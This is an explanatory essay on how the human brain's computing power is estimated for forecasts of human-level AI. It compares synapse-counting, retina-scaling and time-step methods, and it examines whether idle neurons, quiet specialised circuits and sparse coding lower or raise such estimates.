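# Idle neurons, specialised circuits and estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI

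## How the brain's computing power is estimated

Some forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Most of the brain's neurons are quiet at any moment, so it may perform less computation than its size suggests.

### Neurons, spikes and FLOP

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals, and the human brain has roughly 100 billion of them. Signals from other neurons mostly arrive on a neuron's dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and they change the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre (the axon). The axon has many endings, each of which meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. It can release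 chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, and the expected size of that change is the synapse's weight. Many neuroscientists think these weights are the main thing that changes when the brain learns.

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Some neurons can fire at more than 100 Hz, but the average over the whole brain is far lower.

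A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and a computer's arithmetic speed is usually measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 14 zeros). The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4e17 FLOP/s. A figure in FLOP/s for the brain means that a computer performing that many operations per second, with the right software, could do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. It does not mean that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

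### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts to estimate the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Forecasters want this figure because the computation needed to run a human-level system helps them work out how much is needed to train one, and therefore when someone could afford to do so.

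Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which involves counting the brain's working parts and events and estimating the FLOP needed to model each one. Simulating every molecule in a neuron would take enormous computing power, so he looks only at signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing what that cell sends to others, so a model that gets each cell's signals right can leave out or summarise the rest.

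Most of the counting concerns synapses. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 of them, which makes 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain. Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, a range that rests mainly on how much spiking the brain's energy supply can support. Each arrival then costs between 1 and 100 FLOP:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

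The lower figure of 1 FLOP per spike is for a very simple model in which an arriving spike only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Real synapses are more complicated, because the channels that a spike opens take time to close and the release of chemicals is partly random. Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP per spike for the timing effects alone. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers these effects and leaves a margin for other complications.

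The top of Carlsmith's range is 10,000 times the bottom. The computation needed for each synaptic event accounts for a factor of 100, and the number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of ten. The firing rate has more influence than this suggests, because many earlier estimates assumed about 100 Hz. Carlsmith thinks that is much too high, and using it would raise his figures at least a hundredfold.

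This estimate already accounts for the brain's inactivity, because it counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, and their totals are much larger.

Besides simulating synapses, a model must work out from a neuron's inputs whether the neuron fires. Carlsmith counts this computation separately, and the amount depends on which mathematical model represents the neuron. The ReLU, a function common in artificial neural networks, requires the least computation. It outputs zero if the summed input is negative and otherwise passes the sum on. Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model uses two equations and reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the flow of several kinds of ion across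 the membrane.

| Model of the firing decision | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | about 10,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (cell treated as a single compartment) | 0.1 ms | about 1,000,000 | about 1e17 |

Firing decisions add significantly to the estimated computing power, even though every neuron has at least 1,000 synapses. This is because Carlsmith assumes that the model checks every neuron at every time step, between 100 and 10,000 times a second, while a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. At the lowest estimates, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike every ten seconds requires 100 FLOP/s for its synapses and another 100 FLOP/s for its firing decisions.

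The estimate therefore includes computation for idle neurons, though not for idle synapses. Some of this computation may be unnecessary. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that a program could let inputs accumulate over many time steps and then calculate the resulting spikes all at once. If that works, firing decisions would require less computation.

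The estimate must also include learning, because learning new tasks is one of the things the brain can do. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, though it may need less than one because many of the changes involved are slow. He counts this among the largest uncertainties in the estimate. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, because he considers most of them slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. The upper estimates for synapses, firing and learning add up to about 3e17 FLOP/s, but he keeps the range at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to be meaningful.

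### A sufficient budget

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain. This assumes the right software, which he warns could be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

These estimates are of how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith (2020) explains this with a bridge in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one, can count its bricks. If there are 100,000, the builder knows that 100,000 are enough for a bridge, but not how few a better design would need.

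An estimate made by counting a system's parts could be far from its real capacity. Carlsmith tried this kind of counting on the V100, a chip whose capacity engineers know. It has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its capacity at 2e19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can actually deliver. Synapses may likewise be the wrong level at which to count in a brain.

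Counting at too coarse a level would make the estimate too low. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith estimates takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need about 2e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the result as interesting but weak evidence, partly because a smaller network might be enough.

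Published figures vary even more widely than this. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by a research group that had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, reports estimates from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s. Much of that range reflects disagreement about how much biological detail a machine has to copy. But among the simpler estimates, which multiply the number of synapses by their firing rate, Carlsmith found a range of about 1e12 to 1e17 that came mainly from different synapse counts and firing rates, so the assumed level of activity makes a real difference to these estimates.

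### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method estimates the brain's computing power without counting spikes. It starts with one region of the brain whose job a computer can already do, takes the computing power needed for that job, and scales it up to the whole brain. The best-known example is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

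*Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina sends its output to the rest of the brain along about a million fibres, each of which reports on edges or motion in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina produces a new set of detections about ten times a second, which is equivalent to 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is about 1e14 instructions per second.

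This works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was thinking of efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together, rather than simulating each neuron.

The weakest part of Moravec's estimate is the multiplier used to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got 1e13 operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. Carlsmith lists several defensible multipliers, from about 1,000 (neurons) to about a million (synapses), which give anything from 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain from the same retina figure. The retina also does more than Moravec accounted for, such as anticipating motion and signalling that an expected stimulus has failed to appear. Recent neural networks that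 predict the retina's spikes use around 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 1e16 and 1e20 for the brain, although Carlsmith suspects that these networks do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

Moravec's calculation assumes a level of brain activity, even though it doesn't include a firing rate. It scales up from the retina by size, which assumes that every gram of the brain does as much work as a gram of retina processing a scene. Drexler (2019), whom Carlsmith cites on this point, presumed that typical brain tissue is less active than that. If so, the multiplier is too large, unless the rest of the brain does something more complicated with each spike than the retina does.

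### Three meanings of "idle"

The word "idle" can describe three different conditions, and a discount that suits one may be wrong for another.

A silent neuron may simply be between spikes. At an average rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, a neuron fires once every one to ten seconds. Each spike lasts about a millisecond, so even a neuron in regular use spends at least 99.9 per cent of its time not spiking. During that time it still receives signals, between 100 and 10,000 a second if its synapses receive spikes at the same average rate, and each signal can make it more or less likely to fire. Neurons also use energy to maintain their resting voltages. Lennie (2003), one of Carlsmith's main sources on firing rates, estimated that this accounts for 28 per cent of the energy used by the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, while spikes and reversing their effects account for about 26 per cent.

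Silent neurons fire so rarely that ordinary recordings tend to miss them. Carlsmith cites an estimate from Shoham and colleagues (2005) that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be silent. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, so a large silent population would make the true average firing rate lower than the recorded one. Estimates based on energy do not depend on which cells the electrodes detect. Silent neurons add almost no synaptic events to an event count, but they still add to the computation needed for firing decisions if the model checks every neuron at every time step.

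A whole circuit may also be idle because its task has not come up. A specialised circuit is a group of connected neurons that contributes mainly to one kind of task, and these neurons may fire briskly once it begins. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reports that chess machines reached world-champion strength when their specialised processing power was about one thirtieth of his figure for the human brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion, could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to the game. Moravec offered this as support for his retina estimate, but he had not measured the fraction separately, so the example shows at most that the two figures can be reconciled.

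Whether a specialised circuit should count towards the total depends on the purpose of the estimate. Carlsmith wants to estimate how much computing power would be enough for any task the brain can perform, so a circuit that plays no part in chess still counts if some other task needs it.

### Operations and memory

A computer needs memory as well as speed, and inactivity affects the two differently. Moravec estimated them separately. He supposed that a synapse has enough distinguishable states to hold about one byte, so 1e14 synapses would hold 1e14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for every million instructions per second in his speed estimate, roughly the ratio he saw in ordinary computers.

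The memory estimate does not depend on firing rate, because a machine that copies the brain's design has to store a synapse's weight even if that synapse receives only one spike a year.

Computing speed and memory can require very different amounts of hardware. A single V100 performs about as many operations per second as Moravec estimates for the whole brain. But it has only about 3e10 bytes of memory, and Carlsmith calculates that storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s. In his FLOP/s estimates, he assumes that memory and the means of moving data in and out of it are adequate. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synaptic weight in a brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

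## The case that idle neurons inflate the estimates

An estimate of the brain's computing power will be too high if it counts quiet neurons as busy ones. This mistake is easy to make because the usual calculation applies one firing rate to every synapse. If that rate is typical of a busy neuron, the calculation treats all 100 billion neurons as busy at once. Few of them fire rapidly at the same moment, so far fewer spikes cross synapses each second than the total implies. A computer could then match the brain with much less computing power, and forecasters who relied on the higher figure would expect human-level AI too late.

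An electricity company would make a similar mistake if it added up the full power of every appliance in a city and built enough power stations to run them all at once.

The argument is right about several well-known estimates, and it matters much less for newer ones that use lower firing rates.

### Early estimates and their firing rates

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), computer scientist Ralph Merkle took a rate of about 10 Hz from a neuroscience textbook. He multiplied it by 1e15 synapses to get 1e16 synapse operations per second.

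In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a rate ten times as high, assuming that signals cross each synapse at an average of 100 Hz. He also assumed 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5e17, which he rounded to 1e17 operations per second.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate was even higher. In a 1999 book that Carlsmith quotes, he multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2e16 calculations per second. He repeats that total in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he describes every connection as computing simultaneously, with "a hundred trillion things going on at the same time", an assumption that the idle-neuron argument rejects.

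Carlsmith's range for the average firing rate is 0.1 to 1 Hz. Putting that range into the three calculations, and leaving everything else alone, gives much smaller totals:

| Estimate | Synapses | Rate assumed | Original total per second | Total at 0.1 to 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 Hz | 1e16 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| Bostrom (5 bits per signal) | 5e14 | 100 Hz | 2.5e17 | 2.5e14 to 2.5e15 |
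| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 per second | 2e16 | 1e13 to 1e14 |

Merkle's total falls by a factor of 10 to 100, Bostrom's by 100 to 1,000 and Kurzweil's by 200 to 2,000. The three estimates use different units, so the totals are only roughly comparable with one another or with a figure in FLOP/s, but the reduction factors don't depend on the unit.

Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second seems to be a maximum rather than an average. In a later book, which Carlsmith also quotes, he explained that a connection needs about five milliseconds to reset, which limits it to about 200 actions per second. It may act much less often, such as once in ten seconds.

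In a note to his estimate, Bostrom also treats 100 Hz as equivalent to a simulation that advances in steps of 10 milliseconds. A lower firing rate would reduce the work of such a simulation only if the program could skip the steps in which nothing happens. Bostrom thought his other inputs were probably too high as well.

Merkle had evidence in the same article that 10 Hz was too high. He calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5e-15 joules to travel one millimetre along a well-insulated axon. The brain consumes about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful computation, so all its impulses together can travel at most 2e15 millimetres per second. He then guessed that an impulse meets about one synapse per millimetre, since a person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses on a path of about 100 millimetres. This gives at most 2e15 synapse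 operations per second, or an average of 2 Hz across 1e15 synapses, a fifth of the textbook rate. Merkle considered the two results close enough and settled on a range of 1e13 to 1e16 operations per second, taking the lower end from a calculation based on the retina.

Other authors had used lower firing rates before Carlsmith wrote. The physicist Max Tegmark, in a 2017 book that Carlsmith quotes, assumed about one spike per neuron per second and got 1e15 FLOP/s. That estimate leaves little inactivity to correct for. If the true average is 0.1 Hz, the correction would lower it by at most a factor of ten.

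An estimate can also stay high when the firing rate is low. Sarpeshkar's 2010 lower bound of 6e16 FLOP/s assumed 2.4e14 synapses at 5 Hz. At 0.1 to 1 Hz it would still be between 1.2e15 and 1.2e16 FLOP/s, because he counted at least 50 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Anyone who doubts such a figure has to dispute what a synapse does with a spike, which doesn't depend on how many neurons are idle.

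Bostrom said that the true value "might be much lower" than 1e17, but his reason was redundancy. He thought that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. A computer doesn't have this noise, so it might replace the whole pool with one number. Carlsmith lists a similar possibility among the reasons his own range could be too high. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. This reduction in computing power would come from active neurons that duplicate one another's signals. It could apply on top of a low firing rate, but it needs separate evidence.

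### Time-step counts and event counts

Some estimates are high even though they don't use a firing rate. A time-step count assumes that a simulation updates every synapse at every time step. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and a time step of one millisecond, Carlsmith gets 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. At one FLOP per update, that is 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. A shorter time step or a more complicated update would raise the estimate.

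Most of these updates process no spike. A synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second is updated 1,000 times per second, so at most one update in a thousand coincides with a spike. For the same synapses, a time-step count is therefore 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as an event count, which includes only the spikes that arrive.

According to Carlsmith, various experts routinely count by time step, including Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), who studied what it would take to emulate a whole brain on a computer, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram. A commenter on a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used the same method. The commenter took 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, assumed that each connection operates 1,000 times a second, and arrived at 6.8e16 operations per second. Counting events for the same connections at 0.1 to 1 Hz would give 6.8e12 to 6.8e13 per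 second.

A time-step count can accurately describe what a certain kind of program does. It becomes an overestimate when someone takes it as the amount of computation the brain performs, or as the minimum any program would need. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), whom Carlsmith cites, built a simulator of the cortex that avoids much of the waste by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, though it still updates each neuron at every step.

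Carlsmith makes his sparse FLOPs assumption for simple models in which a synapse's weight stays the same until the next spike. He warns that the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude if the assumption is wrong. A further practical difficulty is that AI chips often multiply by zero, which adds nothing to the result. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain.

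AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain performs 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). TEPS measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a network, and in the brain a traversed edge is a spike crossing a synapse. The estimate lies inside Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second, but this is weak confirmation because Carlsmith drew on AI Impacts' average firing rate (0.1 to 2 Hz) when he chose his own. That firing rate and the group's figure for synapses (1.8e14 to 3.2e14) multiply to exactly the limits of its TEPS estimate.

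To convert its event count into FLOP/s, AI Impacts then looked at a few real computers, found that they perform roughly 600 FLOP for every edge they can traverse, and applied that ratio to the brain. The result, which Carlsmith reports as about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, is as high as some of the early estimates even though it starts from a low firing rate. The ratio comes from how engineers build computers, so it may have little to do with what a spike does.

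### Byrnes's estimate

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), the post that drew the comment about 68 billion neurons, makes one of the most detailed cases for a low figure. Byrnes asks how much computing power a human-level AI would need to run once someone knows how to build one. He counts an AI as human-level only if it can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allows programmers a few years to make the system efficient.

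Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second and lowers the top to 1e14. He thinks 1e14 is a much better guess than 1e15 for the number of synapses in the brain. He thinks the larger number comes partly from an unexplained figure in a talk by Markram, and partly from a calculation that rounded several inputs up and gave every neuron as many synapses as the cortex's large pyramidal cells. He also prefers a rate of 0.1 Hz to 1 Hz. Some small neurons fire much faster, but they have little effect on an average across synapses.

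These preferred values give 1e14 × 0.1 = 1e13 synaptic events per second. Byrnes counts one FLOP for each, and suspects that even this may be too many, because one model of how cortical neurons process their inputs needs only simple logical operations. He then adds a margin and calls 1e14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". That is close to the 8.3e13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090, a graphics chip sold for gaming computers. After also considering memory, he estimated a 75 per cent chance that one such computer would be enough, and he stood by that estimate in a June 2024 update.

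Idle neurons explain only a small part of the gap between Byrnes's estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s and the top of Carlsmith's range, 1e17 FLOP/s. Of that factor of 10,000, the lower firing rate accounts for a factor of 10, the lower synapse count for another 10, and counting 1 FLOP per spike instead of 100 for the remaining 100. A reader could accept everything Byrnes says about inactivity and still arrive at 1e15 FLOP/s by keeping Carlsmith's 100 FLOP per spike.

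Byrnes believes that the real requirement is lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers could write the brain's learning method directly for a chip instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He acknowledges that he doesn't justify that number. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz computer, about 1,000 times as fast. In the 1990s, people had played the same games on 25-megahertz computers with imperfect but adequate imitations. The example shows how much more computing power an exact copy can need, but it doesn't show how much of a neuron's behaviour can safely be left out.

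Byrnes also argues in his post that most of what a person knows is "dormant" at any given time, and that a piece of knowledge takes part in thinking only if it was active recently or if some current thought leads to it. In his example, Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. It doesn't, until she mentions a drawing she made of him in the eighth grade, and then he sees the resemblance at once. If Bob's brain compared the painting with everything it had stored, he would not have needed the hint.

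Byrnes applies this conclusion to memory traffic, the rate at which a computer must fetch stored numbers before it can calculate with them. He had estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through the entire store 100 times a second, and if most knowledge is dormant it would not need to. In the 2024 update he raised the estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The same chip could read that larger store ten times a second. (Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, disputes both the memory estimate and its consequences for hardware.)

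He does not reduce his FLOP/s estimate to account for dormancy. The low firing rate in the estimate already accounts for inactivity, so a second reduction would be double counting.

### Counting the same inactivity twice

The average neuron fires less than once a second, partly because most of the brain's circuits are not busy with any one task. The average rate therefore already reflects some of this idleness. Multiplying the number of synapses by that rate, and then by the fraction of circuits in use, counts that idleness twice. The mistake is tempting because each step sounds reasonable on its own.

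Suppose that a brain has ten circuits with 1e13 synapses each. One circuit is working on a task, and its synapses receive spikes at 1 Hz. The other nine are idle, with a background rate of 0.05 Hz. The number of synaptic events per second is then:

Active circuit: 1e13 × 1 = 1e13

Nine idle circuits: 9 × 1e13 × 0.05 = 4.5e12

Total: 1.45e13

The brain has 1e14 synapses, so the average rate is 0.145 Hz. A researcher who measured this average correctly and multiplied it by the number of synapses would get the right total, 1.45e13. If the researcher then reasoned that only 10 per cent of the brain is in use, the total would fall to 1.45e12, about a seventh of what the active circuit does alone.

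The 10 per cent discount would make sense for someone who had measured only the active circuit. Applying that circuit's rate of 1 Hz to the whole brain gives 1e14 events per second, about seven times too high. A tenth of that, 1e13, is nearly right and omits only the background activity. So a researcher can use either the rate of active neurons with the fraction that are active, or the average rate of all neurons with all the synapses. Using the average rate with the active fraction discounts the idle neurons twice.

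Someone could still argue that the background spikes contribute nothing and that a computer could leave them out. In this example, that would reduce the total from 1.45e13 to 1e13, which is less than a third. The reduction would be larger if the idle circuits had a higher background rate, but a higher rate would also make them less idle.

An average firing rate measured with electrodes may need some further reduction, because electrodes favour active cells. Carlsmith relies mainly on energy-based averages, which cover every neuron, so his event count already includes most or all of the reduction for inactivity.

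An average can also understate how powerful a computer needs to be. If a second circuit in the example became active while the first was still working, the total would rise to 2.4e13 events per second, and a machine with just enough power for the average would fall behind.

### Costs that remain when neurons are quiet

An event count charges almost nothing for quiet neurons, but other parts of a brain model may still need computation for them.

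Firing decisions are the clearest case, because many simulations check every neuron at every time step. Suppose the brain in the example has 1e11 neurons, divided equally among its ten circuits. With Izhikevich's model and steps of one millisecond, firing decisions take about 1e15 FLOP/s, of which 9e14 is for neurons in the nine idle circuits. At one FLOP per event, all the synapses together take 1.45e13 FLOP/s, roughly a sixtieth of what firing decisions take in the idle circuits.

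Counting computation only when a neuron fires might remove most of this excess. Sarpeshkar, as Carlsmith reads him, does this, counting 1,200 FLOP per firing, enough to run the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond. At the example's average rate, that comes to about 1.7e13 FLOP/s, compared with 1e17 for running the same model continuously. Nobody has shown that a program can always identify in advance which neurons it can skip, and Carlsmith leaves the question open.

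A neuron that sends no spikes down its axon may still be active in its dendrites. Moore and colleagues (2017), whom Carlsmith cites, recorded electrical spikes within the dendrites of pyramidal cells and found five to ten times as many there as in the cell bodies. Carlsmith is unsure how much these dendritic spikes matter to the brain's performance. He notes that if a model had to calculate the effects of 100 or 1,000 separate parts of each neuron's dendrites at every time step, the total computing power needed could easily rise by the same factor.

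Some cells pass on information without spiking. The light-sensitive cells of the retina release chemical signals continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Other neurons have direct electrical connections, called gap junctions, through which small voltage changes can pass even when neither cell fires. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a model can treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each gap junction would need as many updates as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second. An average of one gap junction per neuron would be enough to match the updates at all 1e14 synapses. Carlsmith still doubts that gap junctions add much to the total, mainly because the experts he consulted treat their role as minor.

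It is harder to settle whether neurons learn when they do not fire. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argues that they do, because proteins inside the cell, together with local voltages, process information without a spike (Dettmers 2015). He counts this among the reasons to think that the brain's computing power is far greater than simple estimates suggest. Carlsmith cites a rough figure from Bhalla (2014) of a million chemical "computations per second" in each neuron. Across 1e11 neurons that would be 1e17 per second, whether or not the neurons fire, although a chemical computation is not necessarily equivalent to a FLOP.

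Much of this chemistry is slow, so it may need little computing power. Reactions inside synapses can take seconds, and biologists call gene activation rapid if it happens within minutes. But a slow change may depend on quantities that a model has to update often. A simple learning rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. For the whole brain, applying the rule only when a spike arrives would require 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s, while applying it at every synapse every millisecond would require 3e17 to 5e18 FLOP/s.

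Byrnes expects the computing power actually needed to be near or below the lower of these ranges. He guesses that the cortex changes its connections only where something surprising has happened, and that learning matters for fewer than 1 per cent of the spikes that reach a synapse.

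## The case that quiet circuits still count

People who hold the opposing view agree that most neurons are quiet at any moment, but they deny that the quiet ones are surplus. Many belong to specialised circuits that a person will need for another task, perhaps within seconds. A machine with no equivalent of those circuits would fail at that task.

This is a good reason to think the circuits have to exist. But an estimate in FLOP/s would rise only if many of them also had to run at the same time, and most of the arguments for this view don't support that stronger claim.

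### Matching everything a person can do

A person can lose part of the brain and still do many things well, so it might seem that an estimate could leave that part out. Carlsmith considers the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. It contains about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80 per cent of the brain's total, yet a few people without one reportedly have close to normal intelligence.

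He doesn't accept an 80 per cent discount. The cerebellum makes up only about 10 per cent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which seem to have relatively few synapses, so leaving out the cerebellum would probably lower a synapse count by much less than 80 per cent. He also wants a figure that covers every task the brain can perform, and he finds it very plausible that some, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, depend on the cerebellum. He applies the same reasoning to other missing parts of the brain. He would be surprised if evolution had kept large, energy-hungry regions that no task required, and even if a computer could do without some of them, he doubts that this would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of ten.

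Doing a wider range of tasks can require a computer to store more without running faster. Carlsmith's figure has to be enough for each task on its own. He says in a note that it need not be enough for a "superbrain" that matches the best human at everything simultaneously. Suppose calligraphy takes 2e13 FLOP/s, chess 3e13 and conversation 4e13, and each uses different circuits. A computer that does one of these at a time needs 4e13 FLOP/s, not the total of 9e13, but it has to store the circuits for all three.

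The gap between those two speeds would shrink if a single task needed nearly the whole brain. Paul Christiano expected that at least some tasks do, and that the brain's way of performing them is close to the most efficient possible. If he is right, a computer could not save much computing power on those tasks by leaving circuits out or using a better method. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

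Even a task that uses most of the brain might not keep most circuits busy at once. One of Carlsmith's examples is reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. A reviewer reads, calculates, recalls other papers and writes, mostly at different times, so they could use most of the brain over the week but never most of it in the same second. The brain's energy supply also limits the total number of spikes, so an event count that applies the average firing rate to every synapse should come close to covering such a task. Christiano's expectation is therefore a good reason not to set the estimate below that count, but a weak reason to set it higher.

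A machine with a narrower job may need less computing power. Carlsmith expects that many tasks, perhaps including language processing and scientific reasoning, don't need the whole brain. Byrnes's standard is a machine that can do science as well as von Neumann, and such a machine wouldn't need a circuit that helps only with calligraphy.

### Information in the silence

A silent neuron can contribute to a message, because its silence rules out every message in which it would have fired.

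If exactly ten of 1,000 neurons are active, there are about 2.6e23 possible sets of active neurons, so which ten are active can convey log2(2.6e23), or about 78 bits. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives.) Ten neurons alone, each either on or off, have only 1,024 possible patterns and can convey at most 10 bits. The other 990 neurons therefore raise the capacity almost eightfold without adding any spikes.

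Naming the active neurons gives the same figure. Naming one neuron out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so naming ten takes about 100. The order of the names doesn't matter, and ten names can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so about 22 bits can be subtracted, leaving 78.

Neuroscientists call this kind of arrangement sparse coding: a small and changing subset of a large group of neurons represents each thing. Kelly Clancy, a neuroscientist writing in Nautilus' *Here’s Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015), describes it as a compromise between two extremes. In a dense code, any number of neurons can be active at once. At the other extreme is the "grandmother code", in which each neuron stands for one thing, such as your grandmother, and fires for nothing else. For 1,000 neurons the three codes compare as follows:

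| Code | Neurons active at once | Possible patterns | Bits | Bits per active neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | about 500 | about 1e301 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Sparse | 10 | about 2.6e23 | 78 | 7.8 |
| Grandmother | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The last column matters for a brain because spikes use a lot of energy. The sparse code carries almost four times as much information per active neuron as the dense code, and it can still represent far more things than there are neurons.

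Nautilus credits the idea to two papers, Bruno Olshausen and David Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996) and Bell and Sejnowski's *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters* (1997). Olshausen and Field trained an artificial neural network to represent images. They limited how many units could be active at once and required the units' information to overlap as little as possible. The units came to respond to short edges in particular places, much as neurons in the visual cortex do. This match with real neurons is good evidence for sparse coding in the early stages of vision. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, and Clancy points out that sparse coding doesn't explain why a small minority of neurons fire hundreds or thousands of times as often as the others.

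The timing of spikes can carry information in the same way. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) divides time into short slots that each either contain a spike or don't. If a neuron fires at an average rate r and the slots have length t, each spike can convey at most about log2(e/rt) bits, where e is about 2.718. If one slot in 100 contains a spike, this maximum is about 8 bits, close to the sparse code's 7.8. Real neurons convey less than the maximum, though experiments on several sensory systems found more than one bit per spike.

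Each spike carries more information when spikes are rarer, but a neuron that fires less often still conveys less in total. With one-millisecond slots, the formula gives at most about 81 bits per second for a neuron firing at 10 Hz, 11 at 1 Hz and 1.5 at 0.1 Hz. Quiet neurons therefore make a brain more efficient, but it does less than it would if they were all busy.

Bits are also a different measure from FLOP. A program can store the 78-bit message as a list of ten neurons and pass on signals from only those ten. If each active neuron sends a spike to 1,000 synapses, ten neurons cause 10,000 synaptic events, while 1,000 neurons would cause a million. The other 990 neurons have to exist because the message depends on which ten of the 1,000 are active, but they cause no synaptic events.

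The 990 silent neurons may still need some computation, since something has to determine which ten of the 1,000 fire. In a brain, each silent neuron receives signals but doesn't reach its firing threshold. A program that works the same way may have to calculate all 1,000 firing decisions to find the ten. Carlsmith's estimate already includes this computation.

Clancy suggests in Nautilus that quiet neurons may also be a reserve for learning. When researchers trimmed a mouse's whisker, the neurons that became more sensitive to the remaining whiskers were the ones that had been less active. If that holds more widely, a neuron that does little now may affect what the animal can learn later. A computer would need some spare capacity for the same purpose, though it wouldn't have to run it until it was needed.

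### Many units on a small power supply

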